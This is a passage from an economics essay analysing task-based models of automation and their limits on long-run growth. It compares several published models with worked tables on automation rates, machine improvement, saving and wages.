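The US figures are not far from balance. Before depletion, the capital term rose by about 3.5% a year. At an automation rate of 1.7%, that would balance at a capital share of about 41%. The actual share averaged 35% and reached 42% in 2023. The 3.5% is a provisional estimate, so the closeness may not mean much.

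It is less clear why an economy would stay near such a balance. Exact balance seemed a knife-edge to Aghion and colleagues, although they cite a related model in which something similar is the best choice. They also simulated an economy that alternates between 30 years of steady automation and 30 years of none, with productivity growing by 0.4% a year throughout. Capital's share rises in the automating periods and drifts down in the others. At one point the simulated economy has a high capital share and slow growth, rather like the recent United States, but they describe the exercise as highly stylised. Automation can also be the stronger force, as in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model in which data drive automation. There, the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs the falling cost share of tasks already automated, and capital's share tends to one even though the tasks are hard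 to substitute.

### A Cobb-Douglas economy made of rigid tasks

In *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) asked what tasks would have to be like for automation to continue forever with steady growth and constant income shares.

In this model, tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). Each task takes either one unit of labour or some amount of capital, and tasks are ranked by how much capital they need. Firms automate up to the point in the ranking where a machine costs as much as a worker. If machines improve at the same rate at every task, steady growth requires a power law. When capital earns a third of income, for example, a task twice as far up the ranking must need eight times as much capital, and tasks must be a quarter as common at that point.

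Now suppose wages rise eightfold relative to the cost of capital. The cut-off doubles. Each unit of output then takes half as much labour and four times as much capital, so capital per worker rises eightfold, in step with the relative wage. That is an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and labour, even though the elasticity between tasks is zero. All the substitution comes from automating more tasks. Total output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula

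Y = A·(ZK)^α·L^(1−α),

where A is general productivity and α is capital's share. If only Z grows, steady growth is α/(1 − α) times the growth of Z. At α = 1/3 and 5% a year for Z, that is 2.5%, and the manual tasks in a unit of output also shrink by 2.5% a year. It is the constant-x case again, with σ at zero.

The argument here depends heavily on the power law for task difficulty. Drozd and colleagues describe one way it could arise. New goods appear at random at a steady average rate, each brings new tasks, and machines then improve exponentially at those tasks, which produces a power-law distribution of difficulty. They offer this only as a suggestion of where to look for an explanation. A strict power law also implies an infinite number of very easy tasks, but they show that a version without them behaves almost identically.

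They are more definite that the balance would be upset if machines improved only at the tasks on the verge of automation. No task would then get cheaper at the moment it switched from labour to machines, and labour's share would fall. They suspect that information technology works somewhat like this, because adding chips and code to a machine can reduce the work of building machines much more for difficult tasks than for easy ones.

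### If σ equals one

Zeira's model also produces a Cobb-Douglas function, but it does so by setting σ between tasks to one. Its exponent is the automated share of tasks, which economists usually write as a in this setting, so it rises with every task that machines take over. In Drozd and colleagues' model, the exponent α stays at a third however far automation goes.

Output growth is then a times the combined growth of Z and K, plus 1 − a times the combined growth of H and L. On a steady path capital grows as fast as output. Substituting that in and solving gives

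growth of output = a/(1 − a) × growth of Z + growth of H + growth of L.

The multiplier a/(1 − a) reflects reinvestment. Machines that are 1% better raise output by a per cent, saving turns that into a per cent more capital, which raises output by another a² per cent, and so on. Here is what 2% a year of improvement in Z contributes:

| Automated share a | Multiplier | Contribution to long-run growth |
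|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.0% a year |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38% |

The economy would reach these rates slowly. If capital were growing by 3% a year just after a rose to 0.95, and 5% of it wore out each year, capital's growth would take about 70 years to reach 16.5%. The multiplier grows through successive rounds of reinvestment, each of which takes time.

Under the constant-x schedule, 1 − a shrinks exponentially toward zero, so the multiplier has no upper limit. If Z grows at any steady rate, the growth rate of output therefore rises without limit. Output still stays finite at every date because people always have some tasks left.

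If Z does not grow, the growth rate still rises as the economy automates, because diminishing returns to capital weaken when labour matters less. But it rises only towards the fixed rate sZ − δ, which is 7.5% a year in the earlier example. Trammell and Korinek give both results.

Once machines also improve, automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year is therefore enough for super-exponential growth at σ = 1, but not at σ = 0.3. In Zeira's model, where σ = 1, the share of spending that goes to automated tasks can't shrink, however cheap they become, so better machines matter more as automation spreads. When σ is below one, buyers spend proportionately less on whatever gets cheaper, and growth settles at x/(1 − σ). This rate becomes very large as σ approaches one, so there is no sharp break in practice. With x at 2% and σ at 0.9, growth would be extraordinarily fast but would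 level off at 20% a year.

### New tasks for people

So far the list of tasks has been fixed. If new manual tasks also appear, the number of manual tasks falls more slowly. For example, if firms automate 2% of manual tasks each year while new ones add 1%, the number falls by only 1% a year. At σ = 0.3, the labour ceiling then rises by 1.4% a year instead of 2.9%. If new tasks add 2% a year, this source of growth disappears.

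Taken literally, this is odd, because adding an essential task lowers output when σ is below one. Trammell and Korinek conclude that creating one would never be worthwhile in such a model. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoid the problem by having new tasks replace old ones, with people more productive at each new task than at the last. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, the total number of tasks stays the same and firms automate as many tasks as they create. The automated share is then constant, and output per person grows at the rate at which people's productivity rises from older tasks to newer ones. The economy behaves almost as if b were fixed and H were growing.

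Growth settles at a constant rate whether automation or task creation is faster. If automation is faster, the two sources of growth add up. For instance, if people's productivity at new tasks rises by 1% a year and the manual share, counting new tasks, shrinks by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1% + 1%/0.7, or 2.4% a year, given enough saving. If task creation is faster, people end up doing nearly all tasks and growth falls back to 1%.

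Whether the creation of new tasks keeps pace with automation depends on incentives. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between man and machine*, argue that automation raises productivity by more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces, and firms gain more from inventing tasks that use it. They call this a powerful force towards balance but say that nothing guarantees it will be strong enough. Incentives also slow automation research when it gets too far ahead of the capital stock, because firms lack the machines to use the new methods and further research has no immediate value.

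One way to handle this is to measure automation net of new tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) does so by defining each rise in its automation threshold as the increase left after subtracting any new work for people. The x in the growth formula should also be read as a net rate. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 1.7% a year does not subtract new tasks, because they asked only about tasks that had been essential since 1950. On their view, inventions are new ways of doing old tasks, so there is nothing to subtract. If some of today's manual work is new, the net rate has been lower than 1.7%, and so has the growth it can support.

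## Automating faster with machines that do not improve

At a constant automation rate x, growth settles at x/(1 − σ) if there is enough saving. If x keeps rising, the labour ceiling on output grows ever faster. Suppose x starts at 2% and doubles every ten years. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling's growth rate goes from 2.9% a year to 11% after 20 years and 46% after 40, and it keeps rising without limit. Automation is still incomplete at every date, leaving people some tasks.

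Output cannot follow the labour ceiling for long if machines do not improve. In the earlier example, with Z at 0.5, 25% saving and 5% wear, capital grows too slowly to keep up once x passes 5.25%, which happens after about 14 years on this schedule.

### Why growth stays bounded

A limit exists for every schedule of automation, and it follows from the capital ceiling. Dividing that ceiling by K gives

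Y/K < Z·b^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is below one, the right-hand side falls as the automated share b rises. As long as people don't take tasks back from machines, b never drops below its starting value b₀. Output per unit of capital therefore always stays below the fixed number

M = Z·b₀^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output is always less than M times capital, so capital, which grows at sY/K − δ, must grow more slowly than sM − δ. Even if people invested all their output, capital could not grow faster than M − δ. Output therefore stays below a curve that grows exponentially at the rate M − δ. Its growth rate cannot rise without limit, because output would then eventually exceed any such curve.

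With Z at 0.5, σ at 0.3 and 5% wear, the limits are:

| Automated share | Output per unit of capital (at most) | Capital growth if people save 25% (at most) | Capital growth if people save everything (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 29% a year | 130% a year |
| 81% | 0.68 | 12% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.58 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 7.7% | 46% |
| Approaching 100% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 45% |

Automation lowers the limit on capital growth because it spreads capital over more tasks. As b nears one, the limit approaches sZ − δ. Davidson (2021) makes the same point in a footnote to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. The saving rate cannot exceed one and the depreciation rate is fixed, so growth can keep rising only if technology keeps improving.

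Output can grow faster than capital for a while. On the 2.9% growth path described earlier, the capital stock was worth 3.2 years' output, so each unit of capital produced about 0.31 units of output a year. A burst of automation could raise that to about 0.5, increasing output by about 60% without any new capital. But such gains end once output per unit of capital nears its limit.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, output becomes infinite at a finite date when data-driven automation is combined with capital accumulation, but growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates. Productivity in that model also rises with output, so it is not a counterexample with fixed machines.

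### When automation outruns capital

A firm gains little from being able to automate a task if it has no machines to spare. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyze what happens when capital is short. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and technology determines the most complex task that a machine can do. A unit of capital and a worker are equally productive at any task that both can do, so Z and H have the same value, which Korinek and Suh call A.

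While capital is plentiful, firms use it for every task they can automate, and people do the rest. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital. The situation changes once machines are able to do more than a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks. Spreading capital over all of those tasks would leave each of them with less output than the manual tasks, so firms leave some automatable tasks to people. At those tasks one more worker is worth exactly as much as one more unit of capital. The two are perfect substitutes at the margin, and output becomes

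Y = A(K + L).

Once the share of tasks that can be automated reaches a threshold, the wage and the rental price of capital both equal A, and making more tasks automatable no longer raises output. The threshold depends only on the amounts of capital and labour, not on how hard it is to substitute one task for another.

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour, 60.8% of tasks automated, A at 0.5 and σ at 0.5. These values imply an output of 2.14 and a wage of 1.40. If technology suddenly made many more tasks automatable while capital stayed at 4.6, output would rise until machines did 82% of tasks. By then, output would have risen 31% to 2.8 and the wage would have fallen 64% to 0.5. Making more tasks automatable beyond that point, even all of them, would change neither output nor the wage.

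From then on, growth depends on saving. As people build more machines, firms use them for the automatable tasks that people are still doing. People's share of tasks is L/(K + L), which shrinks no faster than capital grows. The automation rate firms achieve is therefore bounded too, even if technology would permit an unbounded rate. Wages stay at A as long as capital is scarce, however much output grows.

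Korinek and Suh also work out the long run for an economy that keeps automating a constant share of the remaining tasks. In their calibration, people save enough for capital to grow by 18% a year near full automation, which gives:

| Automation rate permitted by technology | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| 6% | 12% | 12% |
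| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| 18% or more | 18% | 0% |

An economy whose automation rate keeps rising moves, roughly speaking, down this table. Output growth rises to 18% and stays there. Wages keep up with output until the automation rate reaches 9%, then grow more slowly, and finally stagnate. (The paper prints that labour's share of income tends to one when the automation rate is between 9% and 18%. Wages grow more slowly than output in that range, so it must tend to zero.)

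### Where the 18% comes from

People in Korinek and Suh's model choose how much to save. The more capital earns, the more they are willing to put off consumption, and near full automation their consumption grows at the rate

(A − ρ − δ)/η.

Here ρ is people's impatience, at 4% a year, δ is wear, at 10%, and η measures how strongly people prefer to keep consumption even over time. With η at 2 and A at 0.50, growth is

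(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18, or 18% a year.

For capital to grow by 18% after losing 10% to wear, people must invest an amount equal to 28% of the capital stock each year. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output, so this is 56% of output. Putting that share into sZ − δ gives the same answer:

0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18.

The 56% saving rate is derived from the 18% growth rate, so the second calculation does not independently support the first, but it shows how much the result depends on saving. The same machines would give growth of only 2.5% a year if people saved 25% of output, and 40% if they saved all of it. Korinek and Suh describe their parameter values as standard, but an economy that invests more than half its output forever would be very unusual.

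### Four automation scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four automation schedules. In "business as usual", firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year.

In their two AGI scenarios, the manual share of tasks falls linearly to zero over 20 years or over 5. The automation rate, meaning the share of remaining tasks that becomes automatable each year, therefore rises without limit. It is 5% with 20 years to go and 50% with two years to go. Growth still settles at 18%, even though few schedules could be more extreme. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years.

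In the fourth scenario, many tasks are automated quickly, but a long tail of tasks takes much longer to automate. Wages collapse early on, as in the five-year scenario. By about year 9, people have built enough machines for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to recover. Output then grows more slowly, because further growth has to wait for the tail to be automated.

In all four scenarios A stays fixed. Korinek and Suh let it rise only in an extension that automates research.

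### A surge, a high rate or a rising rate

Forecasts of "explosive growth" often merge three claims: that growth will surge for a while, that it will settle at a high constant rate, and that its rate will rise without limit. When σ is below one, a surge requires only a burst of automation and enough machines, even if people keep some essential tasks forever. A high constant rate requires continued automation and enough saving. For the rate to rise without limit, machines must also keep improving. Growth could reach 30% a year in any of the three cases, so we could not tell which one we were in from that figure alone.

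Davidson supports each of these claims under different assumptions. He sees a better than 10% chance that world output will be growing by over 30% a year by 2100. His main argument for this assumes AI that can replace people very widely, including in research. If people keep some fixed set of essential tasks, he argues only for a temporary surge in growth. For example, if the number of human carers eventually limits growth, output of everything else could still grow extremely fast while care is a small part of spending. The surge ends once care takes up most of GDP. Peak growth depends on how fast firms automate the other tasks, how fast people build capital, and how productive carers are at the start.

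Davidson's high constant growth rate comes from full automation after technology has reached its physical limits. The rate is then sZ − δ with Z at its maximum, which could be very high. For a rate that keeps rising while people still have some work, Davidson describes a schedule in which firms automate half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds in the second and three quarters in the third, leaving people with 50%, then 17%, then 4% of tasks. Davidson calls this schedule perhaps as plausible as automating a constant share each year, but does not predict it. The footnote about improving technology matters for this kind of schedule.

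Davidson also doubts that a preference for human carers, athletes or priests would prevent explosive growth. A group without that preference could grow very fast by itself. If human services took up nearly all spending, the share spent on machine-made goods would approach zero, including the share spent on weapons and control of resources. Davidson thinks some governments and companies would refuse to let that happen. They might well, and if they kept spending a constant share of income on such goods however cheap they became, σ would effectively be one and the limits here would no longer apply.

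Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue for each claim separately in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Their argument that the growth rate rises without limit relies on automated research improving technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for a high constant growth rate holds technology fixed. If a computer can do a worker's job, people can increase the workforce by investing in more computers. From the brain's computing power and the price of AI chips, they estimate that the computing for one worker-equivalent costs about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough for growth of 30% a year. The estimate is fragile, because if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save all their output. The calculation also leaves out robots and wear. If machines wear out at a rate of 30% a year, the required saving doubles to 40%. Erdil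 and Besiroglu note that chip prices have been halving about every 2.5 years, which would help a great deal, but falling prices for equally good machines count as a rise in Z.

Their case for a surge leaves people with 10% of tasks and assumes that the automated tasks have unlimited inputs. Under the same power law as the labour ceiling, output rises 100-fold at σ = 0.5 and 27-fold at σ = 0.3. These gains would mean average growth of 58% or 39% a year if spread over ten years, and about 10% or 7% if spread over 50. They require the 10% to be a share of the tasks people do today. If it were a share of all tasks, and machines already did 81% of them, the labour ceiling would rise only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.5 and 2.5-fold at σ = 0.3.

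Assuming unlimited inputs is generous when machines don't improve. Capital growing at 7.5% a year takes about 60 years to rise 100-fold, and even at 18% it takes more than 25. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem, noting that all the world's computing hardware could perhaps run 100 million simulated workers at most. They consider the surge argument less robust than their other two arguments.

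Epoch AI, the research group where both authors worked, later tested some of the obstacles. The simulations in its *AI and explosive growth redux* assume that developers underinvest in research because others capture part of its value, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Even with all three obstacles at once, growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation. This is evidence for very fast growth at that point, rather than for a growth rate that keeps rising while people still do essential work.

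A forum post, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, supports only the surge when automation stays incomplete for ever. It adapts a 2023 model, also by Davidson, in which the computing used to train the largest AI system determines how many tasks AI can do. The post adds a permanent cap on that number, on the grounds that regulation or customers' preferences may protect some jobs:

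| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | Years with growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81% a year | 2037 to 2100 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038 to 2072 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

The surge can last for decades, but growth eventually falls to the rate of the slowest-improving task. With no cap on automation, growth peaks at 85% and stays in double digits indefinitely. The shares of tasks automated are measured from a starting point of almost zero today, so they are not comparable with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already do 81% of tasks. Growth peaks higher than it would with fixed machines because hardware and software also improve in the underlying model.

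The post also includes a version without a cap, in which some tasks need up to a billion times more computing than the rest. Growth sometimes peaks before full automation, especially when the hardest tasks are few but take a long time to automate.

### Falling machine costs with a fixed endpoint

A recent model shows how easy it is to assume rapid progress in machines without letting that progress raise long-run growth. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) documents the model, a calculator that accompanies Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the grant-maker that also published Davidson's report. The calculator estimates what developing countries would lose if AI raised their growth later than growth in rich countries. In the central case, a ten-year delay leaves their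 incomes at about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay.

Latham-Proença assumes that the cost of machines of a given quality falls by a constant percentage each year. As costs fall, machines become cheaper than workers at harder and harder tasks. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve, which the calculator spreads over 15 years.

In this model, falling machine costs affect only which tasks firms automate, although they would normally count as a rise in Z. Under full automation, a unit of capital produces a fixed amount, which Latham-Proença writes as q, so growth is constant at sq − δ.

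Latham-Proença takes the 18% directly from Korinek and Suh as a published benchmark and does not estimate q. With 25% saving and 5% wear, growth of 18% would need a q of 0.92, nearly double Korinek and Suh's 0.5. Latham-Proença states in the note that the figure is neither an empirical estimate nor a precise forecast.

If firms automate only some of the tasks that people do at the start, growth at the end of the 15 years is lower:

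| Share of remaining tasks automated | Growth at the end of the transition |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% a year |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |

The lower two figures come from an assumed interpolation. Latham-Proença starts with growth of 2% before the transition and 18% after full automation, and adds 5 percentage points for wear to get 7% and 23%. Automating each additional tenth of the tasks multiplies the total by the same factor, about 1.13. With half the tasks automated, the total is 12.7%, and subtracting wear leaves 7.7%. The task model does not imply this smooth curve, because growth would also depend on how much capital people had accumulated along the way. Latham-Proença acknowledges this and chose the curve for simplicity.

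The 12.1% and 7.7% growth rates are also unlikely to last. If people keep a quarter or a half of their present tasks and q stays fixed, extra capital adds less and less to output, and growth eventually falls back to the combined growth rate of the workforce and its productivity. Growth slows even though the model combines tasks in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1), which is more favourable to growth than a σ of 0.3. Full automation, by contrast, could sustain a constant 18%. If falling machine costs also let each unit of saving buy more capital, growth after full automation would keep rising instead of stopping at 18%.

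## Automating faster with machines that keep improving

If automation proceeds at a steady pace, growth settles at a constant rate however fast machines improve. If automation accelerates but machines don't improve, the growth rate stops rising at a limit set by saving. If automation accelerates and machines also keep improving, neither limit applies, and growth can keep accelerating even though people still do some essential tasks at every date.

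Suppose the automation rate x grows at a constant rate h, and Z, the output of one unit of capital at any automated task, grows at a constant rate g. The number of workers, their productivity H at manual tasks, the saving rate s and the rate of wear δ stay fixed. The growth rate of output then eventually rises at the smaller of h and g. If h is 3.5% and g is 1%, a growth rate of 10% becomes 10.1% a year later and doubles in about 70 years.

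### The slower of two rates

The labour ceiling grows at x/(1 − σ). Since σ is fixed, this growth rate rises in proportion to x, at rate h.

Once machines do nearly all tasks, the capital ceiling is close to ZK. An economy producing at that ceiling would grow at g + sZ − δ, as it would under full automation. When sZ is much larger than g and δ, this growth rate itself grows at almost exactly rate g.

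Output cannot exceed either ceiling, and it stays fairly close to the lower one. If h is smaller than g, saving can eventually supply all the capital needed to reach the labour ceiling, and output follows that ceiling. If g is smaller, capital falls behind and output follows ZK. If the two rates are equal, which side limits growth depends on their levels.

Trammell and Korinek describe a simpler version of the principle. When inputs that are hard to substitute grow at different rates, output eventually grows at the rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of income approaches one. Here both sides accelerate, so the outcome depends on how fast each growth rate rises.

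This pattern follows from the model's two ceilings, but no one has observed it in real economies. The deduction depends on the assumptions behind the ceilings, above all that σ is below one.

It does agree with Trammell and Korinek at the two extremes. They write that before automation is complete, a rising Z only adds to effective capital. Growth stops rising once there is enough capital for every automatable task, and capital's share of income then falls to zero. That is right when firms automate at a constant rate or not at all, so that h is zero. After full automation, output is ZK, and steady improvement in machines makes the growth rate rise without limit. Labour no longer limits output, so only g matters. In the 2025 revision of their survey, they add that the growth rate then rises at the same rate as Z.

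Trammell and Korinek come closest to the case in between when they discuss accelerating labour-augmenting progress. By itself, such progress raises growth only until capital becomes scarce, but they note that growth can keep rising if capital-augmenting technology advances in parallel. When σ is below one, automation is itself labour-augmenting, so an accelerating x can have the same effect.

People never run out of tasks along this path. If x starts at x₀, their share of tasks after t years is the starting share multiplied by

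exp(−x₀(e^(ht) − 1)/h).

This shrinks extremely fast but never reaches zero. Output stays finite at every date too, so the growth is double-exponential.

### When manual tasks set the pace

Suppose machines improve faster than automation accelerates, so that g is larger than h. Output follows the labour ceiling, and with a constant saving rate, output per unit of capital eventually grows at rate h. Z grows faster, so the output of machines at their own tasks rises relative to total output, and its price falls. At σ = 0.3, capital's share of income falls at a rate of about 2.3 times the gap between g and h. If the gap is two percentage points a year, the share halves every 15 years.

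Nearly all income then goes to workers, and wages accelerate along with output. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough relative to capital accumulation. Here, the automation rate can meet that condition even while rising without limit, if machines improve quickly enough to outpace it.

The fall in capital's share depends on machines being equally good at every task they can do. If newly automated tasks absorb a lot of capital, as in Jones and Tonetti's accounts, capital's share would move towards one instead of zero as x rises without limit. The growth rate of output would still rise at rate h, so the model's result for growth is much more reliable here than its result for who receives the income.

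### When machines set the pace

If h is larger than g, capital becomes the obstacle in two stages. First, x/(1 − σ) overtakes the growth that saving and better machines can support. Firms still automate every task they can, but output falls behind the labour ceiling. Later, x itself overtakes the growth of ZK. Eventually there are too few machines to do every automatable task, so firms leave some to people.

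As in the earlier case with fixed machines, capital and labour then become perfect substitutes at the margin, and output is

Y = ZK + HL.

People's share of tasks can now shrink only as fast as ZK grows. The growth rate of output approaches g + sZ − δ, which itself keeps rising, but at rate g. Capital's share tends to one, while the wage falls to H and stays there.

It is hard to judge how low that wage would be because nobody directly observes H, the amount one worker could produce if tasks no longer differed in scarcity. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of the production function can fit past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation.

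A large gap between h and g might not last. Trammell and Korinek point out that improving the machines becomes more valuable once faster automation no longer helps firms use their resources better. Research would then shift towards whichever of the two was holding growth back. The schedules here leave out this shift and take both rates as given.

### A worked example for year 60

Suppose x starts at 1.7% a year, Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US private business, and doubles every 20 years, which makes h about 3.5%. People do 19% of tasks at the start, and σ is 0.3.

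| Year | Automation rate | People's share of tasks | Growth of the labour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% a year | 19% | 2.4% a year |
| 20 | 3.4% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| 60 | 13.6% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 80 | 27% | 0.01% | 39% |

By year 60 the labour ceiling is about 135 times its starting level, although the number of workers and their skill at manual tasks have not changed.

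For the capital side, Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model with investment at 20% of output, wear at 5% a year and a capital stock worth 2.5 years' output. Let Z start at 0.5. With machines doing 81% of tasks, these numbers imply that capital earns 29% of income, somewhat below the US average of 35% since 1950, so 0.5 is a reasonable round figure. In year 60, the capital side then allows:

| Growth of Z | Z in year 60 | Growth of capital (at most) | Growth of output at the capital ceiling | Side that sets the pace |
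|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 0.50 | 5% a year | 5% a year | Machines |
| 1% | 0.91 | 13% | 14% | Machines |
| 3.6% | 4.3 | 82% | 85% | Manual tasks |

The labour side allows growth of about 19% in every row. If machines do not improve, the economy can sustain only about a quarter of that. If they improve by 1% a year, it can sustain most of it. At 3.6% a year, the capital side has far more capacity than the economy can use, and doubling Z again would hardly affect growth.

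These figures are limits on growth rather than forecasts. For a given saving rate, the capital figures are close to strict, because automation is by then so nearly complete that spreading capital more thinly makes almost no difference. The labour figure is looser, because output that starts well below the labour ceiling can briefly grow faster than the ceiling does. If machines became cheaper instead of better, output at the capital ceiling would grow at the capital rate, without the extra few points in the next column, because a lower price doesn't improve existing machines.

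The result is very sensitive to the growth of Z, which is one of the least certain numbers here. The 3.6% is Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people. Halving their measured automation rate cuts that estimate to 0.1%, and if Z grew that slowly, the capital side would allow less than 6% in year 60.

A doubling of x every 20 years has even less support. The estimated US automation rate has barely changed since 1950, so h has been close to zero. If the estimates are roughly right, US machines have improved without automation speeding up, which gives steady growth in this model. General-purpose AI may change h.

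### A check that needs no value for Z

Nobody measures Z directly, and its meaning becomes blurred if machines are better at some tasks than at others. A simpler check uses only output and the capital stock. Capital grows at sY/K − δ, so for capital to grow by 20% a year with 20% investment and 5% wear, output per unit of capital must be

(0.20 + 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25.

Output per unit of capital is 0.4 today in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, about a third of that. The economy now takes two and a half years to produce goods worth as much as its capital stock, and it would have to do so in less than ten months. Growth of 30% a year would require 1.75 units of output per unit of capital, which would shorten the time to about seven months.

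The calculation assumes that output and capital grow at the same rate. If output per unit of capital rises by 3.5% a year, capital can grow about 3.5 percentage points more slowly than output, and output growth of 20% requires a ratio of about 1.1. A burst of automation could also briefly raise output growth to 20% without the ratio reaching either figure.

If output per unit of capital increased in step with Z, the rise to 1.25 would take 32 years with machines improving by 3.6% a year, and 114 years at 1%. But Jones and Tonetti's accounts imply that output per unit of capital input in US private business has fallen by close to 1% a year since 1950, even though machines improved at the tasks they were doing. Anyone who forecasts very fast growth that lasts therefore has to explain what would reverse this trend, or why people would invest much more.

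### Why saving cannot replace better machines

Raising investment from 20% of output to 100% would multiply sZ by five. Machines improving by 3.6% a year would do the same in 45 years and could then do it again, whereas investment could not rise any further as a share of output.

Less extreme targets would also require high investment. At today's 0.4 units of output per unit of capital, growing capital by 20% a year would require investing 62.5% of output, and more if the extra capital had diminishing returns.

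The opposite worry is that people might save less as they get richer and so stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek examine this for an economy in which capital no longer depends on labour. Each unit of capital earns Z, so the reward for saving rises along with machines' productivity. Korinek and Suh's formula for the growth of consumption, with Z in place of A, becomes

(Z − ρ − δ)/η.

This rises without limit if Z does and η stays bounded. The acceleration stops only if people become more and more reluctant to give up consumption now for more later as they get richer. With η at 2, investment settles at about half of output.

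While manual tasks limit growth, people can save much less without slowing the economy much. In year 60 of the example, Z grows at 3.6% a year. With Korinek and Suh's values of 4% for impatience (ρ) and 2 for η, people would accept consumption growth of 19% a year only if a unit of capital earned about 47% a year. Investing around 9% of output instead of 20% would make capital scarce enough to earn that much. Capital would then receive about a fifth of all income, and growth would still be close to the 19% that the labour side allows.

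### Why better workers cannot replace them either

If people's skill at manual tasks, H, grew at an ever faster rate, the labour ceiling would accelerate even if x stayed constant. But the capital ceiling does not contain H, so with fixed machines the economy would soon run short of capital. Trammell and Korinek, who leave out wear, put the turning point where the growth of effective labour reaches sZ. In the example with 20% investment, 5% wear and Z at 0.5, growth would stop rising at about 5% a year, however skilled people became.

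This holds only when σ is below one. If σ equals one and capital does a share a of the tasks, output per unit of capital is

Y/K = Z^a·(HL/K)^(1−a).

When σ is at least one, output has no upper limit, because enough effective labour can always make up for poor machines. Accelerating progress in H would then be sufficient for super-exponential growth. When σ is below one, some essential tasks can only be done by machines, and doing other tasks better cannot make up for poor machines.

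General productivity gains, which raise the output of all tasks alike, can take the place of growth in Z because they raise both ceilings. The capital side requires that a unit of capital produce more at its own tasks, whether or not the gain is specific to machines.

### Three ways automation could end

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run possibilities. Some tasks may stay manual for ever, the manual share may shrink towards zero without reaching it, or machines may take over the last task at some finite date. They say that the outcome in the middle case is not obvious, and that they have constructed examples in which growth explodes and others in which it stays finite. For given schedules of x and Z, the joint condition separates them:

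| Ending | Long-run growth if Z is fixed | Long-run growth if Z grows at rate g |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent core of manual tasks | None | None |
| Manual share shrinks for ever, constant x | Constant | Constant |
| Manual share shrinks for ever, x rising at rate h | Bounded | Double-exponential, with the growth rate rising at the smaller of h and g |
| Full automation at a known date | Constant, at sZ − δ | Double-exponential, with the growth rate rising at g |

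The table assumes that the workforce and its skill at manual tasks do not grow. If they do, an economy with a permanent core can grow at the sum of their growth rates.

A permanent core can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose x follows the schedule in the worked example, but machines can never do the last 5% of tasks. For 38 years the path is the same as it would be without the core, and the growth of the labour ceiling rises from 2.4% to 9% a year. Then automation stops, and the ceiling stays at nearly seven times its initial level. Output can still rise towards it, but the acceleration is over. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in simulations of a richer model calibrated to US private business, where growth paths with and without a permanent core of 3% of tasks are indistinguishable for about 75 years. A few decades of accelerating growth would therefore be poor evidence that the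 acceleration could continue.

If every task is automated by a known date, labour no longer limits output after that date. Suppose machines take over the last task when Z is 0.5, with 20% investment, 5% wear and machines improving by 3.6% a year. Once output is close to ZK, it grows by about 9% a year at first, 19% after 20 years and 41% after 40. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy like this in which the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. Their economy grows much faster than this example, but growth accelerates in both because each generation of machines is better at making machines.

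Full automation raises long-run growth only if manual tasks would otherwise have limited it. If h is already larger than g, the automated tasks limit growth well before automation is complete, and growth tends towards g + sZ − δ whether or not people keep a vanishing share of the work.

None of these endings gives hyperbolic growth. As long as people still do a fixed fraction of tasks, however small, labour puts a finite ceiling on output, so output could become infinite only at or after full automation. Even then, Z is finite at every date if it grows exponentially, and capital that starts finite and grows at a finite rate also stays finite. Hyperbolic growth would require Z to become infinite at a finite date. That could happen if higher output made machines improve faster, and Trammell and Korinek find this in some models where capital can replace people in research as well as in production.

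## When better machines are what causes automation

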